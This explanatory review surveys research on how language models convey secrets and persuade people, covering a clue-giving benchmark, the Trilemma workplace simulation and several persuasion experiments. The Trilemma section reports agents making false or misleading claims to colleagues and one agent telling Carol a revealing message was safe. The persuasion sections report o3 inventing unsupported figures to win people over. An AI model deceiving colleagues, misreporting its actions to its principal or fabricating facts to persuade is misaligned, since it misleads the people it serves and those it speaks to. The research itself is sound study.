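The Chameleon combines choosing a clue with voting and guessing. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) isolates the choice of clue. A model sees up to 12 words from a category, learns which one is secret, and writes a message of at most five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick this message out from five decoys written without knowledge of the secret. A chameleon who doesn't know the secret must guess it from the message. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good clue because the ally, thinking of a hat, will recall the magician's trick, while the chameleon, looking at a list of clothes, probably won't.

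Three other language models play both readers. *Utility* is the probability that the ally picks the right message, and *leakage* is the probability that the chameleon picks the secret word, both rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100%. The score for a message is

utility × (1 − leakage).

There were 1,394 combinations of word list and secret. The averages for some of the senders were:

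| Sender | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 34% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 59% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| A synonym for the category | 31% | 8% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 75% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 12% | 10% |

People's clues were about as useful as those of the better models but leaked far less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored below a rule that names the category in another way and ignores the secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the secret mostly by writing clues that were almost as useless to the ally as random words.

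Asking GPT-5.4 to reason first made its clues more useful to both readers. Utility rose from 63% to 84% and leakage from 50% to 68%, so its score hardly changed. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to describe the word better rather than to consider what the chameleon would infer from the description. Having the model write a clue and then a clue to that clue raised Gemma's score from 35% to 41% but barely helped GPT-5.4.

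Leakage to a language model may differ from leakage to a person. When Avsian and Heck gave people the ally's and the chameleon's tasks, the models agreed with the most common human answer on 89% of the ally items but only 67% of the chameleon items. However, the gap between 34% and the larger models' leakage is probably too wide for this disagreement to explain.

### When the other reader is in the same channel

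The instructions in these games specify that someone must not understand the message. An assistant at work usually has to notice this for itself. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where four employees' AI agents decide on Slack who will do which job. One of two data scientists, Alice or Carol, must work with Bob. Each has told a colleague in confidence that she refuses to, because of his harassment and sexist comments, and their agents can read those messages. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking anyone who turns down a job for "the actual obstacle", and Bob reads the same channel.

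An agent can give the real reason and break the confidence, give a misleading one, decline to explain, or accept the job with Bob. The researchers ran seven open models ten times at each of three levels of instruction about confidentiality. Since both Alice's and Carol's agents faced the choice, this makes 140 agents per level. An agent that disclosed the reason could also mislead, so the columns overlap:

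| Instruction about private information | Disclosed the refusal to work with Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Don't reveal it or hint at it | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| A stronger, more specific ban | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The agents could keep the secret when the instruction was explicit enough, but they misled their colleagues somewhat more often when given any instruction to keep it. With the middle instruction, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both jobs properly filled.

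Few of the agents that disclosed the refusal mentioned the harassment. Most wrote something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me". This wording doesn't name Bob, but everyone knew he was the other person in the pairing, and most of these messages went to the channel he was reading.

Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning behind 38 such disclosures. The agents usually recognised the risk early on, but before posting they tended to check only whether the message contained Bob's name or described an incident, not what a reader could work out from it. Among the 14 agents for which the researchers could make the comparison, eight made only this limited check. The other six reconsidered the actual sentence, and five of them posted it anyway.

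One DeepSeek V4 Flash agent reasoned that mentioning "the pairing" would amount to saying that Alice wouldn't work with Bob, and decided not to mention it. Two turns later it drafted nearly the same words and approved them as "honest without revealing content". Another copy, acting for Carol, noted that its draft was "arguably revealing dislike" and wrote a safer version. It then sent the original draft almost unchanged and told Carol that her reason was safe.

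These agents had predicted what the disclosure would reveal but failed to use the prediction, much like the players in the matrix games that Sobotka and colleagues studied. At least one disclosure looks more like a deliberate choice. A GLM-5.3 Flash agent had decided to say nothing, but then the chair announced that he would decide based on the reasons people gave. The agent compared the consequences, judged that disclosure would do less harm than a coin toss, and disclosed, though Carol might not have agreed with that judgment. Procedural pressure, such as a deadline, a ruling or a direct question, triggered the disclosure in all 38 cases.

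The other agents were suspicious listeners too. A model judge reviewed 82 runs with the strictest instruction, under which agents almost never disclosed the secret, and found agents doubting a colleague's truthfulness in 60 of them. A typical reason for doubt was an excuse that was easy to work around, such as a clash with a meeting that could be moved. In 62 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent considered that the other woman might also be avoiding Bob. Having the same secret made this easier to think of, but the chair's agent, which had no such secret, had the same idea in 19 runs.

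An agent can even cause the unravelling through its own answers. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Opus 5 sometimes cited a four o'clock meeting as its reason for refusing the job with Bob. It later admitted that the meeting could move but still refused, explaining that the problem was "the seat, not the timing". Its answers ruled out every explanation except Bob.

A Kimi K3 agent acting as chair was more careful. It suspected a personal reason but decided not to ask, because asking would risk "flushing out interpersonal stuff in a channel with Bob present".

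## Persuading people without planning around their beliefs

The rational bot in MindGames ignores rhetoric, volunteers no information and never changes what it wants. People don't behave this way, so a persuader that fails to persuade the bot may still succeed with people. Moore and colleagues tested this in the other two experiments of their 2026 paper, using people as targets instead of the bot. The persuaders were o3 and other people, and the researchers told participants only afterwards whether they had been talking to a model.

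In Experiment 2, each target played a role with an assigned value function, such as liking safety, disliking development speed and being indifferent to public trust. Targets also received part of the information about the three proposals. They chose a proposal before reading any messages, then talked to the persuader and chose again. Targets earned a dollar whenever they picked the best proposal for their assigned values, and human persuaders earned a dollar for each win.

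In Experiment 3, the targets kept their own values. They said in a survey whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same, and the researchers turned the answers into a value function. In the revealed condition, persuaders could see some of these answers. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Experiment and condition | Games won by o3 | Games won by people |
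|---|---|---|
| 2, hidden | 51% (22 of 43) | 34% (15 of 44) |
| 2, revealed | 66% (23 of 35) | 35% (22 of 62) |
| 3, hidden | 43% (10 of 23) | 37% (21 of 57) |
| 3, revealed | 94% (17 of 18) | 54% (26 of 48) |

The biggest change from the games against the bot was in the hidden condition, where o3 had won only 6% of the time. This time, both o3 and people did far better than the 7.5% baseline for random disclosure.

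o3's lead over people was significant only in the revealed condition (p = 0.005 in Experiment 2 and 0.013 in Experiment 3). In the hidden condition, its leads of 17 and 7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.10 and 0.58). Being able to see the target's knowledge or wishes made a significant difference only to o3 in Experiment 3 (p = 0.005).

Some of these results weaken once the researchers correct for having tested seven hypotheses in each experiment. o3's lead in the revealed condition remains significant in Experiment 2 (p = 0.025) but not quite in Experiment 3 (p = 0.051). The finding that o3 gained more than people from the revealed condition in Experiment 3 is no longer significant (p rises from 0.043 to 0.129). Moore and colleagues' original abstract, from February 2026, said models beat people "across all conditions", but they revised it to claim a significant lead only in the revealed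 conditions.

### The games that didn't count

The researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the value function. This was reasonable because the games are built around a target who starts out preferring a particular wrong proposal. A target with a different first choice may already want what the persuader wants.

But this removed half of the completed games in Experiment 2 and 61% in Experiment 3. It removed the largest share from o3's revealed games in Experiment 3, 65 of 83 (78%). With only 18 games left, a score of 94% is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to almost 100%. Even that range is too narrow if several of the games had the same target.

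Targets made their first choice before o3 had written anything, so o3 can't have caused the exclusions. The high exclusion rate is still a bad sign for the survey. In the 166 completed games with o3 in Experiment 3, the target's first choice matched their survey answers only 41 times (25%), while random choice among the three proposals would have matched about a third of the time. Either many people misunderstood the task, or a set of equally weighted likes and dislikes described their preferences poorly. Some of the remaining targets may have matched by chance.

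When the excluded games in Experiment 3 are put back in, o3's lead in the revealed condition becomes clear (p < 0.001 after correction) and its lead in the hidden condition becomes significant (p = 0.028). The difference between o3's results in the two conditions is no longer significant. This analysis has the opposite problem, because it includes targets who may have needed no persuading. With or without the excluded games, o3 beat the 7.5% baseline in both hidden conditions and beat people in the revealed condition of Experiment 2.

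### Replaying the conversations to the bot

To find out how the persuaders had won, Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden condition of Experiment 2, those facts would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, both for o3 and for human persuaders. This was one game each, whereas o3 actually won 22 games and the humans won 15. In the revealed condition, the facts would have persuaded the bot in 17% of o3's games and none of the humans' games.

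The gap was at least as large in Experiment 3. Over both conditions, o3 won 66% of its games but would have won 12% against the bot, and people won 45% but would have won 4%. Persuaders therefore won people over without disclosing the combination of facts the game was designed around.

The replay doesn't show how well these persuaders would have done against a real bot. In Experiment 1, people won 29% of their hidden games against the bot and o3 won 65% of its revealed ones, far more than the 2% and 17% in the replay. A persuader facing the bot can find out that it hasn't been persuaded and keep going, but one whose target has just agreed has no reason to add the missing fact.

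Labelling errors probably lower the replay scores as well. When GPT-4o missed a disclosure in a live game, the persuader could notice this from the bot's reply and repeat the fact. A human target who understood the message the first time gives the persuader no reason to repeat it.

### Why people were easier to persuade

Part of the answer is how people treat ties. The bot is instructed to stay with its earlier favourite when two options tie. Human targets had no such instruction, and a person who likes two options equally may well pick the one the other player is asking for.

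This makes the game much easier. Only one of the hospital manager's sixteen possible disclosures put plan A strictly ahead, but seven would work if the director broke every tie in the manager's favour. For example, the manager could succeed by praising A's speed without criticising C.

In Experiment 2, targets chose the same option as the bot in 61% of games. In another 20%, they chose a different option that was equally good given the facts they had. Persuaders won about 45% of all games in this experiment, compared with about 4% in the replay, so these ties could account for roughly half of the difference.

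Ties also make the 7.5% baseline too low for human targets. A manager who disclosed facts at random would succeed 35% of the time with two disclosures and 45% with four if the director broke ties in the manager's favour. The human persuaders in the hidden condition of Experiment 2 made 1.9 disclosures per game and won 34% of games, while o3 made 4.4 and won 51%. These rates are similar to the random manager's partly by coincidence, because the hospital is a single example and real targets won't break every tie that way. Still, a persuader could far exceed 7.5% while ignoring the target.

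Moore and colleagues report that in the remaining 19% of games, the target made a better choice than the bot would have, judged with full information. The bot always picks the best option on the facts it has, so the targets can't have beaten it by reasoning better from the same facts. Something else must have helped them, such as an argument, trust in the persuader, a fact that GPT-4o missed, or luck.

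Some games contained a proposal that was better for both players than the target's first choice, so being persuaded often left the target better off. But it didn't give them their best option, because a fully informed target would always choose a proposal that the persuader didn't want. Bonuses in Experiment 2 averaged 55 cents for persuaders and 9 cents for targets.

People also volunteer information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment shows a preference, and one who asks what plan A does for technology shows a gap in their knowledge. In the hidden condition of Experiment 2, o3 asked only 0.4 elicitation questions per game, down from 4.7 against the bot, and still won half its games. Oddly, it asked 2.2 in the revealed condition, where it could already see the answers. Moore and colleagues suggest that talkative targets made the hidden condition more like the revealed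 one, in which o3 had always done well.

They don't think this is the whole explanation. If o3 had picked the right facts based on what targets told it, those facts should have convinced the bot in the replay too. That argument is weaker if o3 often stopped early because the target had already given in.

Finally, people respond to arguments that the bot ignores. In one game about school lunches, o3 wanted proposal B, but the target preferred A because it offered more choice. o3 replied that extra options would waste 15–20% of the food and that studies showed children choosing less healthy meals when they have too many options. The target came to prefer B. In an Experiment 3 game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that B's turbines would improve ecosystem health by around 20% and that local towns would receive a 2% royalty.

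Nothing in the game materials supports these details, so they aren't disclosures in the sense used here. The bot would have ignored them, but a person might reasonably take them as evidence. Some of o3's advantage over people may come from how readily it invents specifics, though the researchers didn't count how often it did.

### Did o3 persuade without planning?

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without using planning theory of mind. They base this on o3, which showed no sign of planning around the target's mind when persuading the bot required it, yet persuaded people at least as well as other people did. Han and colleagues, who trained persuaders to estimate a listener's views, assume instead that persuasion implicitly requires theory of mind.

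The games do show that someone can win people over without the careful selection of facts that persuading the bot requires. A high persuasion score is therefore poor evidence of planning theory of mind, which is the more cautious of Moore and colleagues' conclusions.

Moore and colleagues also say that o3 succeeded without relying on planning theory of mind, which is harder to establish. The human persuaders also scored 2% in the replay, yet Moore and colleagues say that people can plan around another mind but save the effort when the target is cooperative. The same could be true of o3, at least for the part of the task it was good at. Its main failure against the bot was disclosing facts before asking what the bot wanted, and there is much less need to ask when a target volunteers this information.

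The replay can also score a well-planned argument as a failure. In one hidden game from Experiment 2, a human persuader asked what the points in the proposals meant to the target, who said that language models needed to gain public trust first. The persuader replied that regulation now would lead the public to trust the technology later, and the target agreed. The persuader found out what the target wanted and changed the target's belief about how to get it, which looks very much like planning theory of mind. The same argument would not have changed the bot's beliefs about regulation and trust, because they are fixed entries in a table.

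o3 did something similar in a revealed game from Experiment 3. When the target said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 answered that in that case B was "the clear win" and explained why. That could be planning, or it could be a stock argument that the word "oceans" brought up. A better test would use a scripted target who mentions a preference halfway through, with the preference reversed in half of the games. If o3's next message were much the same in both versions, it would be fair to say that it wasn't planning around the target.

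Moore and colleagues suggest a different comparison, based on psychologists' distinction between people who weigh the content of a message and people who go by surface cues, such as how confident or detailed it sounds. They expect human persuaders to do better than o3 with people who weigh the content, but they haven't tested this.

### Telling people more, or telling them what matters to them

If o3 didn't choose its facts to suit the target, it may have been persuasive because of how much it said. It made about twice as many disclosures per game as human persuaders in both experiments, and its messages were around three times as long.

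The best evidence comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

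The researchers gave some models information about the person they were trying to persuade, such as age, party, initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained some models on such data, or used it to select the most promising reply. On average, this tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. The strategy closest to asking before disclosing was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences and views. A prompt based on it did worse than the basic prompt. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that their developers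 had already trained for conversation.

Models often made more false claims when they made more claims overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, because telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

These correlations don't prove that the number of claims is the cause, but a later experiment limited how much models could say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the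 models to human length and speed, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their four-point lead over specially coached debaters disappeared.

Besides reducing the number of claims the models made, the limit may have left them less room to answer what the other person had said. But ratings of the models fell most for strength of argument and for how much participants had learned, and less for feeling understood.

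Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the number of claims matters. One is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one the listener cares about. If so, making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener, because a claim the listener doesn't care about does little harm. In MindGames, a persuader can lose by revealing a fact that appeals to the target for the wrong reason. Persuaders outside such games probably face both situations. A shopper may ignore a feature she doesn't need, but the man selling his flat would lose the nurse as a buyer if he mentioned the cheaper flat upstairs.

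Experiment 2 gives little support to the idea that saying more persuades people. After Moore and colleagues controlled for who the persuader was and what it could see, the number of facts disclosed didn't predict success (p = 0.39), and longer messages were associated with substantially fewer wins (p = 0.012). However, their count of facts covers only the nine official effects, so it leaves out claims like the one about wasted food.

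The 0.43-point benefit of tailoring measures only what a personal profile adds to a conversation, which is less than the full value of knowing what the listener thinks. Every model in the 2025 study could read the person's replies and adapt to them, even without a profile. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it. Some of that difference may come from responding to what people said, though a conversation also has room for more claims.

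Smaller studies disagree about whether personal profiles make a model more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did no better with messages tailored to the reader than with generic ones. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that in debates with 900 people, GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents only when it knew details such as the person's age, education and politics. The same details did not make human debaters more persuasive. Tailoring may have mattered more in this study because the instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, and a persuader that can make only a few points has more reason to choose them well.

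Tailoring an appeal to a mistaken idea of the listener can be less persuasive than not tailoring it at all. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person raised less than generic appeals. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies.

Most of these experiments measure opinions, but persuaders often want people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a model. The prompt that emphasised facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies during the conversation. Opinions changed mainly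 among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.
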